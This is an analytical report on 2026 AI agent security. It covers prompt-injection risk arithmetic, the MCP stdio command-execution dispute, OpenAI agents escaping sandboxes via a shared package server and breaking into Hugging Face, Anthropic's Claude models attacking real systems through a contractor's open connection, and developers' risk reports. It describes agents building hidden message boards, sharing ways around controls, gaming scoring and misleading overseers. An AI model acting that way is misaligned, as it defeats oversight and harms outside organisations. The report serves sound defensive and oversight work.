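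An operator can't calculate the probability that an agent will fail within a year without also knowing how many attacks it will meet. If an agent reads 10,000 documents a day and one in a million is hostile, it meets three or four hostile documents a year. If the developer has measured that it obeys 1% of them, it has about a 4% chance of obeying at least one that year. If attackers become interested and one document in 10,000 is hostile, the agent meets 365 a year and the chance rises to about 97%, even though the developer's measured rate is still 1%.

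An outside test is most informative when the testers can adapt their attacks, try many times and attack the agent as the operator has set it up. The developer's own test is still useful for comparing versions of a model. But a fall in the success rate from 2% to 1% on a fixed set of attacks does not show that the annual risk has halved, because attackers may switch to methods outside the set.

### The Model Context Protocol dispute

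An agent can do more damage if the software that connects it to other programs runs any command it receives. In April 2026, OX Security reported such a weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. Anthropic created MCP in late 2024 and, as Tom's Hardware notes, donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

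The dispute concerns stdio, MCP's method for connecting to a tool on the same computer. The agent's software starts the tool as a local program, using a command it normally takes from a configuration file, and then exchanges text with it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* argues that the official kits run this command without checking what it does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* explains that the command runs even if it fails to start a tool. Strangers can take over the machine if a product lets them influence the configuration.

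OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms and helped several projects repair their products. It also submitted a harmless test tool to 11 online marketplaces for MCP tools, and nine accepted it. That is a success rate of 82%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 98%. Calculating a success rate for the commercial platforms would also require the number that OX tried without success.

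OX's estimates of exposure need more caution. It counted more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. One computer can download the same package many times, so the download count is a poor measure of how many systems are at risk. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that is very critical of Anthropic, OX confirmed 7,374 public servers as vulnerable. The estimate of 200,000 is about 27 times that. Both server figures come from OX, which sells security products, and the page announcing the flaw also advertises new features that detect it.

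### Whose job is it to check the command?

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and repeatedly recommended a change to the protocol. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and described the design as a secure default, with developers responsible for removing or rejecting dangerous input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" is the only word Anthropic itself put on the record, and that the rest of its response is known only through OX.

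The position has a reasonable technical basis. A method for starting local programs has to run commands, and someone who can already choose which programs run on a computer gains nothing new from MCP. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's strongest argument is that sanitising the commands would either break the connection method or move the harmful part one step further along. LangChain and FastMCP, whose software builds on MCP, gave OX similar answers. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, at first called the findings "a shocking gap" in AI infrastructure. Three weeks later, in *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026), he said the flaw looked more like a failure of individual applications to check their input.

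Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that the kits do not try to protect agent programs and tools from each other, because a malicious tool can run any code once the user has started it, and a malicious agent program controls every tool it starts. This reasoning is sound for malicious programs, but in many of OX's cases neither program was malicious to begin with. A legitimate product accepted a command from a stranger and passed it on, and a warning or a check at that point could have helped.

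OX mainly argues that if 200 projects each have to write their own check and 95% do it correctly, ten remain open to attack. Curran agreed that leaving the repair to thousands of separate products means the mistakes will last for years. OX's table of ten affected products supports his view, marking three as patched, six as only reported and one with a warning. In May, OX told Muncaster that the makers of the coding tool Windsurf had not replied and that the product was still unpatched.

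OX proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin lists:

- replace free-form commands with a fixed description of each tool;
- block high-risk programs by default;
- require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using commands that can vary;
- make marketplaces verify who made each tool.

Changes to the official kits could protect a product only after its maker installed the new kit, although OX claims they would protect every product at once. OX's results also weaken the case for relying on a list of permitted programs, because its researchers got around one in a product called Upsonic. The dangerous mode looks like the best of the four. It would let existing uses continue while making it harder for a developer to create the problem by accident. It would not stop a developer who switched the mode on and failed to check the input.

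No one in this dispute reported a failure probability. Estimating one would require knowing the share of deployments where a stranger can influence the command, how often attackers try, and how often other protections stop them. OX's count of servers is at most a rough start on estimating that share. Anthropic based its refusal on a view of who is responsible, which later events can't test the way they can test a forecast. Even if attackers broke into 1,000 companies this way, one could still say that the companies' developers should have checked their input. For an operator, the refusal is like an indefinite deferral, because the vendor has no repair planned.

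### What has changed since April

Muncaster reports that Anthropic updated its security policy to tell developers to take care with stdio. The MCP project published a major new specification on 28 July 2026. Its official summary lists a simpler core, stronger authorisation rules and several additions, but no change to how stdio runs commands.

The security company Akamai studied the specification before its release. According to SecurityWeek, Akamai concluded that the new version removes several classes of weakness but makes security depend more on the quality of each product. Kale (2026), who builds such systems, likewise argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new version moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the companies that run the software. Kale gives no data on attacks. The new version therefore seems to extend the division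 of responsibility that OX objected to.

The project places some duties on the makers of agent software. Under Model Context Protocol guidance, a product that offers one-click installation of local tools must show the user the exact command and get approval before running it. The guidance also recommends, but does not require, running the tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. According to a proposal for the approval rule, two popular code editors already ask for consent. The project also has a security group, open to anyone, whose responsibilities include isolating stdio tools and setting common security defaults, so the kits could still change.

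Approval screens protect users less than they seem to. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler pressed the key to proceed because the machine paused so often, and a person who approves dozens of commands a day may stop reading them. OX found that Windsurf was the only coding tool it could attack without any action by the user. That is a point in favour of the other tools, but their safety still depends partly on the user's attention.

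### Checks and limits within an operator's control

A company that uses agents can find out whether the argument about MCP matters to its own systems, even though it cannot settle the argument. Jeremy Brown of the security company GitGuardian advises building an inventory of where MCP runs, which programs can change its configuration, and which services and business systems it can reach. The company can then check whether text from outsiders can get into a command. It needs neither OX's estimate of exposure nor Anthropic's agreement to do this. If it bought the product and cannot see the code, it can ask the maker for the fixed version number and test a copy that holds no real data.

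The company can also test the agent with planted instructions that would do no harm if obeyed. A few hundred attempts on the company's own tasks can quickly reveal that the agent is much less safe than the developer's figure suggests, though they will not prove that it is safe. Similarly, a handful of crews in a simulator could have shown that the 1% assumption about the 737 MAX was wrong.

Some interim measures make an attack less likely. OX recommends keeping AI services off the public internet, accepting only commands the company has set up beforehand, installing tools only from the official registry and updating affected products. Where no fixed version exists, it advises keeping user input away from the product or switching it off. Muncaster's checklist also includes "block prompt injection", but nobody can yet do that completely, which is why attack success rates exist.

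Other measures limit the damage after an attack has succeeded. They deserve priority because they work regardless of the attacker's method. A sandbox can stop a hijacked agent from reading files outside its task. Passwords and access keys that expire within hours are less useful to a thief. An agent that can read customer records but cannot contact outside addresses has no direct way to send them out. AECL's radiation cut-off on the Therac-25 likewise worked regardless of what had caused the overdose.

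Limiting when an agent can combine private data with outside connections can help much more than using a better model. Suppose a company allows the combination in only one task out of 20, and attackers cannot choose the task. Attacks that need both would then succeed about a twentieth as often, whereas a model that obeys half as many hostile instructions would only halve their success rate. Most of that advantage disappears if attackers can steer the agent towards the risky task, so only a person should be able to start such tasks.

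The company can check these limits directly by having an engineer log in with the agent's permissions and try to open a forbidden file and reach a blocked address. Repeating the test after every update takes minutes. If either attempt succeeds, the company has good reason to switch the agent off until someone fixes the limit.

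## AI test environments in 2026: early warnings and an unchecked contractor

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests in which agents reached the internet from sandboxes meant to keep them offline. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings for weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. At Anthropic, nobody had checked whether a contractor's test environments were offline.

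### Testing with the safeguards off

AI developers measure how well a new model can hack before they release it, to decide what safeguards it needs. A released model normally runs with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. If these stayed on during the test, a low score might only reflect blocked requests, and the developer would learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past the classifiers. Both companies therefore tested without classifiers, although Anthropic's models kept their safety training.

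The isolation of the test environment then becomes the main protection for everyone outside it. Roughly,

chance of an escape = P(an agent tries to get out) × P(the isolation fails when it tries).

Safeguards lower the first factor, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold in these tests when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. By that figure, a test without these safeguards needs isolation 100 times as reliable to carry the same risk. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a single evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident.

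Monitoring doesn't involve the same trade-off. A program that only watches the agents and raises an alarm does not lower their scores, so the test could have included one without defeating its purpose. OpenAI already used monitors to read models' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though that claim is somewhat generous because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from the incident.

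OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. They installed software through a shared package server, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran itself and that could fetch files from the internet. The isolation depended on the agents being unable to misuse this server.

### What OpenAI saw, and when

A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates of the main events. The May events took place in training runs, and most of the later ones took place in ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks.

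| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to reach the internet through the package server, then left notes there for one another | Nobody | Training continued |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | An internal team, at about that time | No action reported |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server; a tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call responders | Staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
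| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Security responders and their leaders | OpenAI repaired the server and paused hacking tests |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again after the tests resumed | Nobody | Tests continued |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nobody | Tests continued until 19 July |

The agents were supposed to work separately, but their notes on the server had grown into a message board where they shared files, passwords and ways around the controls. A team noticed this in late May and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using the server both as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network.

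This was a known flaw by 27 June, because the people advising on whether to stop the run had been told about it. OpenAI does not say why the advisers let the run continue. They may have found an alert about scanning less alarming because it came from a hacking test, where agents are supposed to probe computers. But these agents were probing OpenAI's own network, which was not their assigned target.

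This knowledge did not reach the leaders who handled the response when the server broke down a week later. They did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant, and they treated the event as a compromised server. They removed a password that all the agents shared, blocked the route the agents had used to gain administrator rights and restricted the requests the agents could make. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but only as a side effect. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July.

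After the repair, agents still shared a server that could reach the internet. They were online again less than two days after the rebuilt server started, and they soon made a new message board by writing messages in folder names. AECL had made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it corrected the programming error found in Tyler but left the machine vulnerable to other errors.

The wait may also have made the agents more dangerous. The research model behind most of the July attack had trained while the first message board and the internet route were available. OpenAI later found that training sometimes rewarded the model for exploiting its surroundings, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs. If the wait did make the agents more dangerous, the rate of failure was rising while the fix was deferred.

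On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Over the next three days, agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI asked it the next day, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's investigators found the credentials that connected the attack to their own agents only after another internal alert on 19 July.

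### No recorded estimate of the risk

OpenAI's technical report gives no estimate, numerical or rough, of the risk of continuing, though someone may have made one privately. In late May, work seems to have continued by default. On 27 June, staff explicitly advised continuing. On 7 July, OpenAI approved a restart after making repairs. The repairs gave this decision a stronger basis than the earlier two, but OpenAI does not report testing whether agents could still get out.

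In the 58 days from 8 May to 5 July, agents had got past a major control at least twice, once when they reached the internet and once when they took over the server. A crude estimate, assuming such failures occurred at a steady rate, would have put the chance of another in any given week at about 21%. Without the team's observation in May that agents had reached the internet, the estimate would have been about 11%. The repairs should have lowered the risk, but the much larger tests that followed would have raised it. An attack on another company was less likely than an escape, but even a weekly risk of a few per cent would have been a strong reason to test the repaired server before the restart.

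Such a test needed to be demanding. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. Even if the attempts were independent, three failures are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 63%. The tests that began the next day involved tens of thousands of agents. If each agent had an independent one in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape among 10,000 agents would have been 63%. An agent that escaped could then share its method with the others.

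OpenAI may also have had a more general warning. The Stack quotes a Financial Times report that, after earlier tests in which models escaped their environments, someone warned the company that its training approach "could lead to a breakaway hacking incident". This account is second-hand, and OpenAI's technical report mentions no such warning.

OpenAI admits that it responded too slowly. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have" done so.

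### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited two outside groups, the AI model evaluator METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Their joint account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), confirms that in July about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

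The investigators cannot confirm OpenAI's account of who knew what. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the May training incidents, the effectiveness of the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. It covered events from 26 June, but they saw only one transcript from before the server was wiped on 6 July, and they relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been making improvised message boards since at least May. That supports the dates in OpenAI's report but doesn't show what those researchers knew in May, because they were speaking after the incident.

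The two accounts emphasize different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for answers online. METR found that they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

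Many agents had started looking for a way to cheat because their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing the unsolved tasks might have helped more than protecting the answers, although a task that no model has solved may still be solvable.

METR and Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and the investigators said they had noted any important removals. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting decisions.

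The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for any human team to read in the time available. The model had itself taken part in the attack, which made it a poor choice as an independent reader of the evidence. The investigators spot-checked its findings, but they noticed errors and overly charitable summaries in its work and could not rule out deliberate deception.

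Most of the agents coordinating the attack stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was. OpenAI does not report that anyone stopped them because of the attack, so luck may have limited the damage.

### The contractor's open connection

Anthropic had no comparable warning. It bought some of its hacking tests from Irregular, a company that builds test environments and helps to run them, so it was an operator relying on a vendor for a safety service. In each test, Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew that a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open.

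Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six of them. It later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Irregular had built the test environments for all four incidents, and Anthropic described them in a later assessment.

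| Model | Runs | What happened | When the target appeared real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Recognised this and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
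| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

This was reliance on an untested belief about a supplier's work rather than deferral of a known flaw, because nobody who could close the connection knew it was open. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before testing, monitoring the tests as they ran, or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

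Of these checks, testing the connection would have taken by far the least work. The six runs first identified were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Reviewers picking transcripts at random would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. The connection was open whether or not an agent used it, so someone could have found it before the first run by trying to load a public web page from a test machine.

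Anthropic also used outside contractors to get independent assessments of its models. Irregular's independence may have helped with that, but it was no substitute for checking the test environment.

Without isolation, the main protection was the models' own judgement, which was weaker than Anthropic at first believed. In July, the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its later assessment. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

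Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. These figures estimate the first factor in the formula for escapes, the chance that an agent tries. With an open connection, the second factor is close to one, so harm is nearly as likely as an attempt. The percentages apply to a task with no permitted solution and may not carry over to real systems, but they show that little protection remains when isolation fails in such a test.

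### A warning ignored and an assurance untested

The two failures needed different remedies. OpenAI needed a rule for stopping work after the first escape, and a way to report the escape to the people deciding whether to restart. A basic connection test would probably not have revealed its problem, because its sandboxes had no direct connection and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. Anthropic needed someone to check the contractor's environment before using it. A rule for stopping work would not have helped, because Anthropic had no alert to act on.

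OpenAI's failure is easier to criticise because its staff had evidence that agents were escaping, but Anthropic's problem lasted longer. Anthropic's earliest known incident was in January and it stopped the tests in late July, so at least some of Irregular's environments were exposed for about six months. At OpenAI, about eight weeks passed between the first observed internet access and the shutdown. An untested assurance can leave a hazard in place for longer than a bad decision about a warning, because nobody has a reason to revisit the assurance.

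In both cases, outside information prompted the most useful searches. Matching the credentials OpenAI found with Hugging Face's records confirmed that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to search, and Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attacks. The fourth incident came to light because Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR.

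This is a better record than that of the Soviet plants that received the 1984 letter about control rods and did not act on it. Anthropic also responded to OpenAI's incident by looking for any unexpected internet access, not only the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. A search for that flaw alone would have found nothing, because Anthropic's models had gone through an open connection.

The first search still gave an incomplete answer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, which selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but the reviewer was again one of the company's own models. In a separate test, monitors that read Claude's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A check of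 network records would be less prone to this error because it does not depend on the agent's explanation of its actions.

Environments other than Irregular's also had problems. Anthropic notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own tests of Mythos 5.

### The pauses and the new rules

OpenAI's first pause, from 5 to 7 July, followed the server failure and lasted only until the repair. The discovery on 19 and 20 July led to much longer pauses. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and other research was slowly resuming.

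These measures were a response to the attack, but OpenAI says it was also preparing for the capabilities of its next model, Astra. It describes the burden on its research as significant but gives no figure, so we can't compare it with the burden of stopping a single test on 27 June. Stopping that test would almost certainly have been less disruptive, but a fair comparison would also have to include the harmless work that other alerts would have stopped.

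OpenAI now requires monitoring of the models' reasoning in all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They must therefore justify continuing a run after such an alert, whereas the run on 27 June continued because staff saw no need to stop it. ASN put a similar burden on EDF when it kept French reactors shut until the company had justified restarting them.

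The rule works only if the monitor classifies an escape as severe and someone responds in time. OpenAI is working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers. It is also putting dangerous tests in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so a flaw in one shared server should no longer be enough to let agents out. OpenAI plans to have its own models attack these barriers regularly, which would be a much stronger test than three failed requests, provided the models try as hard as the agents did in July.

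Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since set requirements that contractors must meet before testing unreleased models that lack safeguards against hacking, and has added monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may give it confidential information. That access would let METR investigate what people at the company knew and when, which its agreement with OpenAI had largely prevented.

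## AI developers' risk reports and who can overrule them

The breaches of summer 2026 happened while developers were testing their models. Developers also have to decide whether to release a model with known weaknesses and whether to keep using it themselves. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in risk reports. It lists ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe, tests their capabilities and behavior, accounts for its safeguards, and rates the remaining risk. Because Anthropic is both vendor and operator, it makes the estimate, benefits if the estimate is low, and decides how to respond.

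Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic had no plans to release.

### What "low" means

About a third of the report's 186 pages deal with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic asks whether such a model could use its access inside an organisation to make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering safety research or copying itself to outside computers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a walk-through on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument. Anthropic lists eight pathways to harm and considers three kinds of misalignment: the kind it has already observed, an unknown kind that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, and an unknown kind that appears only in certain situations.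 For each kind, roughly,

risk = P(the misalignment exists) × harm if nothing stops it × P(safeguards fail to stop it).

For known misalignment, the chance that it exists is "high", because Anthropic has seen examples, while the chance that safeguards fail and the level of harm are both "low". For unknown misalignment that appears everywhere, the chance that it exists is "very low" and the chance that safeguards fail is "somewhat low", but the walk-through lists no level for the harm. For unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations, all three levels are "low".

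Anthropic makes these claims without numbers, so a reader cannot multiply them. Suppose the first factor is one for known misalignment, and the second is the chance that the harm would be catastrophic. If "low" means 10% for both the second and third factors, the product is 1%. If it means 1%, the product is one in 10,000. Both risks fit Anthropic's wording, though someone could reasonably accept the smaller and refuse the larger.

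Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low" in February and raised the rating to "low" in August. ITmedia, a Japanese technology news service, attributes the change to the models' behaviour in tests. Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work, tried to get around restrictions and shut down a competing agent. Anthropic thought the evidence could still support "very low". The new rating is a useful warning, but it cannot serve as a decision threshold unless Anthropic also specifies what must happen at each level.

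### The claim that supports the others

Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the monitoring and tests Anthropic relies on. If Claim 1 is true, the absence of observed sabotage is good evidence that there is none.

The strength of that evidence depends on how often monitoring would catch a misaligned model. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before monitoring. If monitoring would catch a misaligned model 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If a misaligned model could hide well enough that monitoring would catch it just 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%.

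Several factors in the formula would also rise together if Claim 1 were false. Suppose the unknown, pervasive kind of misalignment has a 1% chance of existing if Claim 1 is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Suppose safeguards would fail 20% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. If Claim 1 has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of misalignment that safeguards fail to stop is

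0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 2%.

This is ten times the 0.2% that results from assuming Claim 1 is true, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false. With numbers like these, Anthropic would learn more from a hard test of Claim 1 than from refining any of the later claims.

Anthropic's case for its safeguards is open to a similar objection. It argues that a model trying to do harm would probably try repeatedly, that many of the attempts would be monitored, and that staff would notice at least one and step in. If a monitor had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, it would catch at least one of ten attempts 97% of the time. But attempts disguised in the same way can all get past the same monitor. For example, if a monitor had cleared an attempt because of Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation, it would probably have cleared the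 next attempt that came with the same argument.

### Safeguards that were not running

A risk estimate can also be wrong because it assumes a safeguard is working when it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case from the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people rate a model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these presumably had nothing to do with weapons, but they were a large volume of traffic for the safeguard to miss.

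ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and worsened its past rating for this kind of weapon after finding it. Someone could probably have found the gap much sooner by sending a harmless test request that the classifiers should block through every route to the model.

The blog also points out that offensive hacking has no chapter, rating or threshold in the report, although it considers hacking the main reason for the changes in the document. A developer can correctly rate every danger it lists and still miss one it did not list, as the NRC missed corrosion at Davis-Besse.

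### OpenAI's thresholds and its proposal for training runs

OpenAI starts from what a model can do rather than from an estimate of the remaining risk. It calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The April 2025 version sets two capability levels for each danger OpenAI tracks, such as hacking or biological weapons. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

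These thresholds are practical because testers can find out whether a model can break into a well-defended network, while no test directly measures the chance of a catastrophe. But people still have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and at OpenAI those people work for the company. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a committee of its board.

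In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write safety cases before training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Writing one before training would address a gap, because OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training runs in May, and a case written for release would have come too late.

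Developers cannot test a model before training it, so they have to predict its behaviour from earlier models. These predictions are least reliable when the new model is much more capable than the earlier ones. Developers can, however, test how well the training environment is isolated and decide in advance which events will stop the run. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer only if someone outside the project can reject it.

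### Borrowing another model's record

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets developers rely on another model's assessment under certain conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary guidance on complying with the binding duties of the EU AI Act.

A developer that signs the Code must normally have independent outsiders evaluate its model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, says the developer can skip this if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. It must do so partly by showing "comparable performance on benchmarks". It must also know enough about the other model's design and safeguards, which is easy for its own models but hard for a competitor's. Developers also don't have to publish summaries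 for models that are "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the most convincing example of the rule. Suppose Anthropic trains its large model Opus together with the smaller Sonnet and Haiku. If it can show that Opus is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it has little left to do for them. This is sensible because Sonnet and Haiku are less capable than Opus. But a smaller model may be easier to trick. It may also be cheaper and have far more users, and so cause more failures in total even at the same rate per use.

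Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Equal benchmark scores are weak evidence when the tests have become too easy, because two models that both score 99% may differ widely on harder tasks. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can also change when testers switch from multiple-choice to open questions.

One part of Anthropic's risk report makes the comparison in the opposite direction, using the record of earlier, less capable models as evidence that Mythos 5 and Model 2 are not severely misaligned, because the company trained them all in similar ways. The earlier models are sister installations, but they lacked some of the abilities that could make the newer ones dangerous. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The possibility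 of such changes is a strong reason to give the earlier record little weight.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI decides whether it has met these conditions.

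The provision can make sense for misuse, because stricter limits on OpenAI's model add little protection if criminals already get all the help they need from a competitor's. Suppose the competitor's release creates a 1% chance of a disaster each year. A second unprotected model adds almost nothing if the same people would have succeeded with the first, but it could add nearly another 1% if it reaches different people or helps where the first model fails.

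The argument does not work for a model that escapes its developer's control. An agent that breaks out of OpenAI's systems does additional damage regardless of what a competitor's agents are doing. Relaxing safeguards against misuse may be defensible in some cases, but a competitor's carelessness does not justify relaxing the isolation of a test environment.

### What METR's reviews found

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. In the first, a practice report titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk of harmful autonomous action "very low, but not fully negligible". METR saw drafts with and without redactions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report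 on Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one.

The clearest disagreement concerned Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

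METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. METR's tests are the better evidence, since public reports are a weak guide to what happens inside companies. Both support the view that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but because they became available only after Anthropic had released the model, they do not show that Anthropic had good enough evidence at the time.

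METR's reviews of the August report had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their 20 October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

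METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

On the same day, METR published a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had received internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times that pace. METR thought AI was probably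 responsible for most of the increase.

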